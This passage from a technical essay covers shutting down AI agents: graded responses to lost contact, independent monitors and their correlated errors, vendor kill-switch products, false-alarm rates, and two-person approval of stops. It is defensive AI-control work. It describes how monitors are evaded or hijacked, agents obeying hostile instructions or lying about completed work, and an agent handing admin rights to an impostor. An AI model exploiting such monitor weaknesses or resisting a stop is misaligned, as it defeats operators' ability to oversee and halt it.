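| 60 | Drop credentials | Nothing | Services refuse the agent |
| 70 | Terminate | Nothing | A watchdog ends the process |

The stages run from mild to severe, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory also recommends. A false alarm at the first stage wastes very little time. By the earlier arithmetic, 1,000 agents with 1 per cent of heartbeats lost would together make about 855 needless pauses a day. If each pause lasts about 10 seconds, the agents lose roughly 0.01 per cent of their working time. An outage of 40 seconds would pause all 1,000 agents but terminate none.

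The second stage depends most on the agent's judgement. A faulty agent, or one following hostile instructions from a web page, could claim that deleting the backups was part of its current step. The gateway should therefore accept only operations that belong to a step the agent registered before the silence began. It could also refuse to let an agent start any step that would take more than 30 seconds to finish or undo, unless a handover is ready. In the migration, a three-second batch would pass this check, but the six-minute return to the old table would need the separate rollback program.

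An agent's saved notes can help whoever takes over, but they may contain the faulty plan, so they need the review that Lu requires for any saved state.

An operator using Deochake's scheme who wants to allow 60 seconds before credentials lapse would raise the maximum heartbeat age from 30 seconds to 50. This would increase the longest possible zombie window from 41 seconds to 61. If the gateway failed to block new work, 50 agents working at the pace of Deochake's test agents would make about 800 more tool calls in the extra 20 seconds. An operator who can't block new work at the gateway should keep the shorter window.

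The graded response is for unexplained silence. If a person or an independent monitor has decided that the agents are dangerous, a separate stop command should skip the graded steps and immediately drop the agents' credentials and terminate them. The operator may have to repair a half-finished migration afterwards, but that is usually better than letting a dangerous agent continue.

People also need to see which stage an agent has reached. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. An operator who can't tell whether an agent is finishing a step or ignoring the stop may react similarly, for example by switching off the whole database.

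### Lost work or lost service

The argument for stopping at once is simplicity. Every extra stage adds code that can fail and that the operator seldom uses outside a real emergency. The NTSB found the Predator's lost-link profile quite complex, and pilots didn't know what path the aircraft would initially take. One pilot flew to a new area without updating an altitude setting and didn't realise that the aircraft might then fly too low. Cutting off access immediately loses some work, but it is easy to test, and a faulty agent can't prolong the shutdown.

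Operators of critical services reply that suddenly losing an agent can itself be dangerous. If an agent assigns ambulances to emergency calls, cutting it off may leave callers waiting. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that organisations that lose a model will still have to run whatever depends on it. He thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few frontier models. He was discussing the shutdown of a whole model, but a service that loses its agents faces a similar problem.

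This argument supports keeping the service running, which doesn't always require keeping the agent running. Human dispatchers could take over the ambulance calls, and an ordinary thermostat could hold a building's temperature. If the operator has tested such a fallback, an immediate stop is usually acceptable. Without one, the operator has a reason to allow a graded response, but also a reason to doubt that the agent should be running the service at all, because the agent could crash without warning.

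For most office and programming work, a short pause followed by termination is probably enough. Anyone who wants more time before termination should have to name the step that requires it, as spacecraft engineers do for critical events.

### When contact returns

An agent that has only paused can resume when the heartbeats return, because nothing has changed. If it has undone a step or lost its credentials, a returning heartbeat shouldn't be enough for it to resume. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory applies a similar rule to spacecraft. Once a fault response has ended a non-critical sequence, the spacecraft must not restart it on its own, and controllers on Earth decide when to return to normal operations.

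The agent first needs to verify that the returning controller is genuine, and it shouldn't rely on the wording of a message to do so. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A signed reply to a fresh challenge, which Deochake's scheme requires from sub-agents, is much stronger evidence.

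If an attacker took over the old controller, they may still be able to sign with its key, so a person or service outside the controller has to revoke that key and approve a new one. Services can reject an old controller that was only cut off and later reconnects if each approved controller gets a higher number than the last, as in storage-system fencing.

The recovery process also needs protection. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises US space programmes, warns that an attacker could force a satellite into safe mode if that mode bypasses the satellite's encryption. Someone who can block heartbeats can likewise force every agent into its graded response, so no stage of that response should relax a security check.

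Even a genuine instruction may be out of date. Suppose contact returns 12 minutes after the migration stopped. By then the rollback program has moved every order back, and the shop has reopened. The agent still has a correctly signed instruction to move batch 121. If the agent obeys, it will move 10,000 orders out of the table the shop is using.

To prevent this, each instruction can identify the version of the data it was based on. In *HearthNet*, commands refer to a saved version of the household's records, and the root agent rejects a command if the relevant records have since changed. The restarted agent then has to load the current records and get a new lease. When a manager agent fails partway through a job, the root agent sorts its tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It closes the confirmed tasks and reissues an in-flight one only if another running agent can do it under a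 new lease. Otherwise the task waits for a retry or goes to a person. The design assumes that agents may crash but won't deceive, so it offers little guidance on handling an agent that lies about what it has finished.

If the operator stopped the controller because it was faulty, restoring contact doesn't remove the reason for the stop. US regulators set no date for the 737 MAX's return to service. They lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The operator of the 50 coding agents could likewise keep them stopped until someone found out why the orchestrator produced faulty patches and tested the repair.

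## How can an independent monitor be given the authority to stop an agent?

An operator can give an independent monitor the authority to stop an agent by connecting the monitor to a control that the agent can't reach, such as a gateway, and deciding in advance which stops the monitor may make without approval. In the coding example, a monitor might have stopped the faulty orchestrator in less than the 20 minutes a person needed, but it might also have stopped a healthy orchestrator the week before.

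### From observation to stop

The monitor first needs a record of what the agents do. The repository server can record every commit, with the patch and the identifier of the sub-agent that made it, and a gateway can record the orchestrator's instructions. The agents don't write these records, so a faulty agent can't leave anything out. According to Axios, OpenAI's monitor also reads the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a task. Reading this text can give warning before an agent acts, but the text is weaker evidence than a server's log because the monitored model writes it.

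The monitor then checks the record using fixed rules or an AI model. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that a gateway could look for sudden jumps in the number of calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. Fixed rules like these are fast and easy to test, but they would not catch the faulty patches, because the 50 agents are committing at their normal rate to repositories they are allowed to change. The monitor has to examine the code in the patches, using a scanner for known kinds of flaw or an AI model.

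Suppose the rule is to stop the orchestrator when three of the last 20 patches contain a serious flaw. The 50 agents together commit five patches a minute. If one patch in five has such a flaw, the monitor reaches that threshold after about 15 patches, or three minutes.

The next step is deciding whether to stop the agent, and monitors differ most in how much of that decision they make. Some only alert a person that something looks wrong. Others also recommend a stop, name the agent, attach the evidence and prepare the stop, so that the person only has to approve or reject it. A monitor with full authority stops the agent and informs people afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute check makes pausing the default. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within that time.

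Any of the controls that respond to lost contact can also carry out the monitor's decision to stop an agent. With heartbeat-bound credentials, the monitor only has to stop the orchestrator, but it should then check that the sub-agents have stopped committing.

In software, a monitor can be given the authority to stop an agent through a credential with narrow permissions. The credential might let the monitor pause or terminate named agents, but not start them, change their instructions or edit the monitor's own rules. Restarting an agent should require a person, because otherwise a fault in the monitor could restart an agent that should stay stopped.

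### The parts of independence

A monitor is independent if no single fault can both make an agent dangerous and prevent the monitor from stopping it. Anything the monitor and the agent share makes such a fault possible.

If the monitor runs inside the agent's process, it stops working if that process freezes. A separate process on the same machine would keep running, but an agent that gains administrator rights on that machine can probably switch the monitor off. If the monitor logs in with the orchestrator's account, a faulty orchestrator can change whatever the monitor can change, and an operator who revokes the account to stop the orchestrator also disables the monitor.

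A shared data source is easier to overlook than a shared machine or account. A monitor with its own machine and account may still depend on the orchestrator's progress reports. If the orchestrator reports that its patches fix security flaws when they actually introduce them, the monitor will find nothing wrong. The monitor can avoid this by reading the patches directly from the repository. It should also get the agents' assigned task from the original human request instead of the orchestrator's summary.

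The agent and the monitor may also use the same AI model, or closely related ones. The monitor is then likely to miss the same mistakes that the agent missed.

Finally, the same people may run both the agents and the monitor. A team that is late with a project has a reason to raise the alarm threshold, and one administrator's configuration mistake can affect both systems. A separate security team can manage the monitor's settings, but this helps only if the project team can't override them.

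### Different models, similar mistakes

Programs written by separate teams may not fail independently, although engineers once hoped they would. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than independent failures would explain. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem.

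Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong answers. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points to that agreement, and about seven on a second leaderboard with 349 models. When both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

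Buying the monitor's model from another company helps less than one might expect. Models with different brand names can still be similar. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others, which is close to what a monitor does. The grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for models from the grader's own provider or family. In the coding example, an AI monitor would approve a flawed patch if it shared the agent's mistaken idea of secure code. A detection rate measured on flaws that people planted would therefore be too optimistic,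 so the operator should also measure it on flaws that the agents produced.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

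*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

These were difficult language questions, and an answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. The exact numbers won't apply to monitoring agents, but the same pattern appears in forecasting, where events determine the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), which tested models as monitors, reports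 that competent ones agreed much more than weak ones, even when they came from different lineages.

Retraining the same model does little to make a monitor's errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models in the same test was 0.24. However, the paper didn't find that a difference in model family alone was a consistent source of diversity.

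An operator probably gains more by adding a different kind of check than by adding a second language model as a monitor. Security scanners, automated tests and limits on which files an agent may change all have blind spots, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match a language model's. Whether two monitors should both have to approve a stop also depends on how much their blind spots overlap.

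### Three products

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, which it describes as a framework that runs on a data processing unit, a network device with its own processor and software (NVIDIA, 2026). In NVIDIA's reference design, this device sits on the agent's only path to its model.

One part of Sentry inspects the agent's traffic and checks requests against fixed rules. Another reads selected parts of the main computer's memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that this part needs no software on the computer it observes and produces events and alerts. AI models can also classify the agent's messages. Classifying each message before it passes can block a harmful request but delays every request. Classifying messages while the traffic continues avoids the delay but may detect the harm too late to prevent it.

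This design separates the monitor's processor, software and data source from the agents'. The same company often runs both the monitor and the agents, so the operator's independence depends on how the company divides the work.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, and separately claims threat detection "up to 1,000x faster" than software-only methods that install nothing on the monitored computer. No independent test of either claim appears to be public. Speed would matter little in the coding example anyway, because the people needed 20 minutes to notice the fault. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* points out that Sentry enforces predetermined boundaries. Its access rules therefore wouldn't stop sub-agents from committing bad patches to repositories they are permitted to change, though its AI classifiers might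 detect the problem.

Sentry needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026), so many companies can't simply install it. The accompanying open-source software, OpenShell, can run on other computers. It places a supervisor outside each agent's workload. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor adds the real credentials to a request only after the request passes its checks, so the agent never holds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, where people can approve or reject an agent's requests for further permissions.

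The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026 and leaves the decision to use it to a person. An authorised administrator can stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the company network. CrowdStrike promises to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs", but specifies in the same announcement that the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer that runs the agent. So at launch, an agent's process might continue on its own machine after the gateway had blocked it.

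CrowdStrike (2026) claims that its security software runs on hundreds of millions of devices and gives "complete visibility" of agents. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* describes the new features as covering agents that run locally on Windows and macOS. An operator whose agents run on Linux servers should check which controls apply there before relying on them. The monitoring software also runs on the same computer as the agent, so it is less separate from the agent than a device with its own processor.

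Okta, which manages logins and permissions for other companies, also uses the term "kill switch", but according to its support page, an administrator has to operate the switch manually by disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or someone revokes them. Okta advises customers who need a faster response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual stop. Automatic triggers were planned but not available in mid-2026.

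| Product | What triggers the stop | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Sentry | A rule or classifier, automatically | The agent's access to its model, tools and data | Harmful work within the agent's permissions |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | An administrator | Traffic through the gateway, relaunching and network access | At launch, possibly the local process |
| Okta for AI Agents | An administrator, in three steps | New tokens | Use of existing tokens |

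Some smaller vendors also offer automatic stops. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions Trust3 AI, whose product can stop an agent when the agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Any such product is only as reliable as the score it uses. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the difficult part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

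### Why most stops would be false

Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises the alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. If it stops the agent at every alarm, about one in 106 of its 10,094 stops is warranted.

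The monitor is good, but harmful runs are so rare that most alarms are false, even with a small error rate on harmless runs. If it detected every harmful run, still only one stop in 101 would be warranted. For half the stops to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to slightly under 0.01 per cent.

After an alarm, the probability that the run is harmful is just under 1 per cent. By the threshold from the first section, terminating it is therefore worthwhile only if failing to stop a harmful run would do more than about 105 times as much damage as stopping a harmless one. That is very likely true of an agent that can delete a company's backups, but probably not of one that summarises documents.

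The operator also has to know whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per message or per run. At 1 per cent per message, a monitor would raise at least one false alarm in about 63 per cent of harmless runs of 100 messages, if errors are independent.

A detection rate of 95 per cent may be too high. Anthropic reported tests, described by Axios, in which its monitor examined 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each. It missed 20 of them every time and caught eight every time, so it must have caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times. The average detection rate in a single trial was therefore between 23 and 47 per cent. Attacks designed to test a monitor may be harder to detect than ordinary faults. But at these detection rates and the same rate of false alarms, only about one stop in 210 to 440 would be warranted, and the monitor would miss most harmful runs.

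Restricting automatic stops to risky work raises the proportion of stops that are warranted. If one in 500 of the runs that deploy code to customers is harmful, about one in six stops among those runs is warranted. The operator then needs some other protection for the work that automatic stops don't cover.

### Pausing before terminating

A monitor can act on weak evidence with less disruption if it pauses the agent first. The gateway holds the agent's next action while a person or a second check examines the case, and the platform terminates the agent or lets it continue only after that review.

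Suppose that terminating a healthy run wastes $200 of work, while a pause costs $5, including the review. The review confirms 90 per cent of real alarms and 2 per cent of false ones. These invented figures illustrate the tradeoff between terminating and pausing over a million runs.

| | Terminate at every alarm | Pause, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs terminated | 9,999 | 200 |
| Harmful runs terminated | 95 | 85 or 86 |
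| Cost of false terminations and pauses | $2.0 million | $90,000 |

With the review, about three in ten terminations are warranted. But the review also lets nine or ten harmful runs continue that immediate termination would have stopped. Pausing is cheaper overall unless each of those runs does more than about $200,000 of damage. In that case, the operator should terminate immediately or pay for a better review.

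Under OpenAI's procedure, an agent can continue while staff examine the alert. If the monitor paused the agent first, the agent would wait during the 30-minute review instead of working unsupervised. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have about 101 alarms. If each alarm paused a run for half an hour and a run normally took an hour, the company would lose about 0.5 per cent of its agents' working time.

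The reviewers' time is harder to find. One person would need more than eight hours a day to review 101 alarms at five minutes each, and would confirm about one harmful run. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern safety researchers. If the number of agents grew tenfold, the company would need ten reviewers or a more accurate monitor.

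A pause can also cause harm. The agent moving an online shop's orders, for example, would leave the shop closed while it waited for a reviewer. For work like this, the operator has to choose a suitable stopping point beforehand, just as they do for lost contact.

### If the monitor fails

A monitor that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the agents stop whenever the monitor does, every agent is idle for those 43 minutes. If they continue, nobody is checking them during that time.

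Suppose that postponing a run costs $5, one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful runs. Each unmonitored run then has a 0.0095 per cent chance of being a harmful one that the monitor would have caught. On this rough comparison, postponing runs during an outage is cheaper than letting them go ahead unmonitored if a harmful run costs more than about $53,000. The length of the outage doesn't affect this figure, as long as each postponed run costs the same.

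But the calculation assumes that the monitor fails at random. If one fault disables the monitor and also makes the agents misbehave, harmful runs will be more common while nobody can detect them. So the less independent the monitor is, the more reason an operator has to stop the agents when the monitor fails.

A middle course is to keep the fixed rules in force and restrict the agents while the monitor is down. The gateway can let agents read files and run tests but hold commits, payments and deletions. The coding agents could continue to prepare patches, and the monitor could examine the backlog when it was running again.

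The gateway first has to detect that the monitor has failed. The monitor can send it heartbeats, with the timeout chosen as it is for a controller. Heartbeats don't show that the monitor's judgments are correct, so the operator can also feed the monitor a harmless copy of a known fault every hour and check that it raises the alarm. The copy should be one the monitor has always detected before, because otherwise a single miss could be chance.

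The monitor's position can determine whether agents keep running when it fails, even if nobody chose that outcome. Sentry's device is on the only path to the model, so if it failed completely, the agents behind it would presumably lose access to the model. If only the part that reads memory failed, traffic might continue unless the access rules required a recent report from that part. An operator should test both cases before a real outage occurs.

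### A hijacked monitor

Someone who takes control of a monitor can use its authority to stop healthy agents, or prevent it from stopping harmful ones. The more agents the monitor can stop, the more damage a false order does. Competitors, extortionists and angry former employees might want to halt a company's work.

Narrow permissions limit the harm a monitor can cause. If it can stop agents but not instruct them, it can interrupt the work of 50 coding agents but can't redirect them. The operator can also limit how many agents the monitor may stop in ten minutes without a person's approval. This limit should count agents affected rather than orders sent, because a single order to stop the orchestrator ends the work of all 50. An emergency may require stopping all 50, so the operator also needs a way to exceed the limit, such as a separate command that only on-call staff can use.

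A monitor with access to a lot of data is also a valuable target for thieves. For example, a gateway has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so whoever controls the gateway may be able to read company documents and customer data. The monitor should therefore store only the data needed to decide whether to stop an agent and to investigate later. Its log should be kept on a separate system where the monitor can add entries but not edit them, so that investigators can tell which stops it ordered and on what evidence.

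AI monitors are also vulnerable to hostile instructions in the text they read from agents and websites. The operator can limit the effect of these instructions by accepting only a few predefined responses from the monitor, such as "continue", "pause" and "alert", and by keeping fixed rules that apply regardless of how it responds.

### Stopping the wrong agent

A monitor that correctly detects harm can still stop the wrong agent. If 50 sub-agents share one account, the repository's log shows which account made a bad commit but not which agent. The operator then has to stop all 50 or guess which one is responsible. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, told IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity.

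A stop order can reach the wrong agent even if every agent has a unique name. Suppose the monitor orders a stop for sub-agent 17, but the platform has just restarted it with a new task. The order then reaches a healthy agent with the same name. To prevent this, each run can have its own identifier, and the control should reject an order whose identifier doesn't match the running agent's.

The agent that carries out a harmful act may not be the source of the problem. A monitor that examines only commits would trace the faulty patches only to the sub-agents. If it stopped one, the orchestrator could give the same task to another, so the monitor might stop dozens of agents without reaching the cause. The record should therefore link each commit to the instruction behind it. If several sub-agents produce similar flaws after instructions from one orchestrator, the monitor should stop the orchestrator.

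The smallest effective stop does the least damage if the target is wrong. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Okta's manual procedure can affect more agents than intended, because disabling an authorization server also prevents any other agents that use it from obtaining new tokens. An administrator should first check what else depends on the server.

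After the stop, the monitor can check whether the harmful activity has ended. If flawed commits continue to arrive, it has probably stopped the wrong agent or only one of several, and a person should extend the stop to other agents. If the agent belongs to another organisation, the monitor usually can't stop it. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that shares an environment with others can no longer act unilaterally across it. The organisation can still refuse the outside agent's requests and ask the owner to stop it.

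## Does requiring two approvals make shutdown safer?

Requiring two approvals, which security engineers call dual authorisation or two-person control, prevents some mistaken and malicious shutdowns. But it also makes a needed shutdown more likely to come late or not at all. If each approver independently misses one emergency in 20, at least one of them will miss almost one in ten, and the shutdown will not be approved. For most agents, it is better for an operator to let one party order a stop but require two to restart the agents or disable the switch.

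### Four rules for stopping

Engineers who design safety systems for refineries and chemical plants face the same choice with sensors. A sensor can miss a dangerous pressure or report one that isn't there, so many plants have two or three sensors and a rule for combining their readings. The international standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for process plants, cover the choice of rule. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) explains the industry's notation, in which "2oo3" (two out of three) means that two of three devices must vote for a shutdown.

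The parties that vote on stopping an agent can be people, fixed rules or AI monitors. For the table, suppose that each party misses 5 per cent of needed stops, orders a stop in 1 per cent of the cases where none is needed, and makes errors independently of the others. These percentages are invented.

| Rule | Notation | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party may stop the agent | 1oo1 | 5% | 1% |
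| Either of two may | 1oo2 | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both must agree | 2oo2 | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 2oo3 | 0.725% | about 0.03% |

Suppose each party independently misses 5 per cent of emergencies. If either of two parties can stop the agent, an emergency goes unanswered only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But each can also cause a false stop alone, so false stops are nearly twice as common as with one party. If both must agree, one party's mistake is enough to block a needed stop, while a false stop requires both to make a mistake at once. If any two of three parties must agree, an emergency goes unanswered when at least two miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 per cent.

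Industrial equipment follows the same pattern. In Kenexis' example, a single device fails to respond to 3.3 per cent of emergencies. Two such devices fail 6.6 per cent of the time if both must vote for a shutdown, and 0.14 per cent if either can trigger one alone. Requiring both cuts false shutdowns about 1,500-fold, but Kenexis considers it suitable only for plants with low safety requirements, because one failed device can prevent a shutdown. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes two-out-of-three voting as common in the process industry. The refining magazine PTQ (2024) points out that this compromise is no better than one-out-of-two voting at avoiding missed shutdowns, or than two-out-of-two voting at avoiding false ones.

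### Which rule costs least

The best rule depends on how often a stop is really needed. As in the first section, *p* is the probability that it is, and *M* and *F* are the losses from a missed and a false stop. Let *m* and *f* be each party's rates of missed and false stops. Compared with letting one party decide, requiring a second to agree lowers the expected loss when

*pm*(1 − *m*)*M* < (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *f*)*F*

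The left side is the harm from the extra missed stops, and the right side is the harm avoided by having fewer false ones. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier monitoring example, the table's error rates make the second approval worthwhile unless a missed stop is more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false one. In a million runs, the second approval would prevent about 9,900 false stops and let nearly five more harmful runs continue.

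If the agent already has an even chance of being harmful, the threshold falls from 2,100 to about 0.2. The second approval then does more harm than good even if a false stop is four times as bad as a missed one. Requiring two approvals therefore suits routine alarms, most of which are false, much better than a case where someone can already see flawed patches going live.

When one run in 10,000 is harmful, two-of-three voting has the lowest expected loss of the four rules if a missed stop is between about 22 and 41,000 times as bad as a false one. That range is wide, but two-of-three voting needs a third competent party, which may be hard to find. The comparison also leaves out the time spent waiting for votes and the chance that voters make the same mistake.

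### When both make the same mistake

PTQ warns that simple voting formulas omit common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each party's misses come from causes that affect both, such as a log that omits the harmful actions. Both parties then miss 0.5 per cent of emergencies for a shared reason, and each misses another 4.5 per cent independently. If either may stop the agent, the chance of a missed stop is

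0.5% + (4.5%)² ≈ 0.70%

This is almost three times the 0.25 per cent in the table. Adding any number of parties with the same blind spot could not bring it below 0.5 per cent.

Shared mistakes also weaken the protection that two approvals give against false stops. If the two parties share a tenth of their false alarms, requiring both to agree produces false stops in about 0.11 per cent of cases. That is 11 times the figure in the table, but still far below the rate for one party acting alone. The rate of missed stops falls only slightly, from 9.75 to 9.30 per cent.

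The tenth is only an illustration, and the real share for any pair of approvers is probably unknown. It could be much higher for two language models, which often make the same errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more consequential actions need stronger authorisation with fewer shared ways to fail. In the coding example, one approver could examine the patches while the other watched for errors in the software customers were using.

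### The case for a second approval

A second person can catch a mistake that the first misses. Someone who has selected the production agents instead of the test agents will probably click "yes" at an "are you sure?" prompt, but a colleague reading the order may spot the error. A second approval is most useful where a false stop would be very expensive, for example if the agents process a bank's payments.

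People also misuse stop controls deliberately. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. An employee with a grudge could do far more damage by stopping every agent in a large company. If a shutdown required two approvals, that employee would need an accomplice, and an intruder would need a second stolen login.

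*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested a similar protection with language-model agents that needed valid signatures from one signer, two signers or two of three, depending on the policy, before taking a protected action. When the claim was false, the agents carried out the action every time enough signers backed it and never when too few did. The paper presents this as a check of the mechanism in a selected setup, not as a finding about models in general. In another test, agents using a Claude model made use of a two-of-three rule in only 0.8 per cent of cases when the claim was true. AI approvers might likewise fail to complete a justified shutdown.

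Requiring two approvals makes it harder for an attacker to force a shutdown, because they have to threaten or bribe both approvers instead of one. But an attacker who wants harmful agents to keep running has an easier task, because a single refusal now blocks the stop.

A second approver who agrees out of habit adds little except delay. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval prompts start clicking "approve" reflexively. If the second approver approves 90 per cent of the first approver's mistaken stops, the rate of false stops falls only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

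Giving one approver better information may help more than adding a second approver. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models decide whether to approve agents' actions, some of which were attacks. The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks without a trusted display, and 98 per cent when one showed them what would actually happen. Two independent approvers who each caught 30 per cent would together catch only 51 per cent, even if either could block an action alone. The display also made the models refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. For a shutdown, an equivalent display could show the agents' identifiers and the services that depend on them, taken directly from the platform's records.

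### Delay, absence and deadlock

Suppose each approver takes four minutes on average to answer a call, and the platform calls both at once. If their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first answers after two minutes on average and the second after six. Meanwhile, the 50 coding agents keep making a combined five commits a minute.

The last column of this table assumes that each approver is unreachable one time in ten and otherwise misses 5 per cent of emergencies, as before.

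| Rule | Average wait | Commits while waiting | Missed stops, including absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 4 min | 20 | 14.5% |
| Either of two | 2 min | 10 | 2.1% |
| Both must agree | 6 min | 30 | 26.9% |
| Two of three | 3 min 20 s | about 17 | 5.7% |

At the faster pace of Deochake's test agents, 50 agents would make about 14,000 tool calls in six minutes. If the platform called the second approver only after the first had agreed, the average wait would be eight minutes. A control that can cut off an agent within milliseconds, as NVIDIA claims for Sentry, can't make up for minutes spent waiting for approval.

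An operator can measure how long its own stops take by recording the decision to revoke an agent's authority and the technical stop as separate timestamped events, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes. If two people must approve a stop, the operator should also record the time of the first approval to show how much of the delay came from waiting for the second.

An available approver may miss more than the assumed 5 per cent of emergencies. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One person could stop the escalator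 in both cases, and the delay in February came from people's reluctance or failure to press the button. Pilots, who have much more training, abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

Approval software can block a shutdown when an approver doesn't respond. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, sends sensitive actions to a human and cancels or holds them if nobody answers in time. That default is sensible for large payments, but if an operator sends a shutdown order through the same process and nobody answers, the agents keep running. A stop order should instead take effect if the second approver hasn't refused it within, say, 60 seconds.

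Requiring two approvals also keeps the agents running when the approvers disagree. If the second approver works for the agents' vendor, the customer gives that vendor a veto over stopping its own agents.

Some organisations in effect require more than one party to agree to a shutdown, even though they never chose that rule. Perez observes that different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting stop, so nobody can stop the system alone. For example, one team may be able to end the agents' processes while another controls their tokens, a third the deployment pipeline and a fourth the network. If a complete stop needs all four teams and each independently fails to act 5 per cent of the time, 18.5 per cent of stops will be incomplete.

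Regular drills can recover some of the lost reliability. An approver's permission may have lapsed, or the telephone number on the list may be wrong, and nobody will know until someone tries to use them. PTQ gives simplified formulas for hidden equipment faults, in which the average chance of a missed shutdown is *λT*/2 for one device and *λT* for two that must agree, where *λ* is the rate at which hidden faults occur and *T* is the time between tests. Two approvers tested every month are therefore about as reliable as one tested every two months. This applies only to faults that a drill would reveal, and a drill won't reveal that both approvers would misjudge a real emergency.

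### What NIST says about urgent responses

Many organisations take their security rules from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), leaves each organisation to decide which commands need two approvals, so it doesn't single out shutdown. NIST presents the rule as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

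The current text, Revision 5, tells organisations to "consider the risk" of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Earlier wording was firmer. The copy published by the security company Tenable says organisations "do not require" dual authorisation in those circumstances. A related requirement on STIG Viewer (2013), a website that republishes US military security rules, says organisations should not use dual authorisation in such cases because the second approval may take too long.

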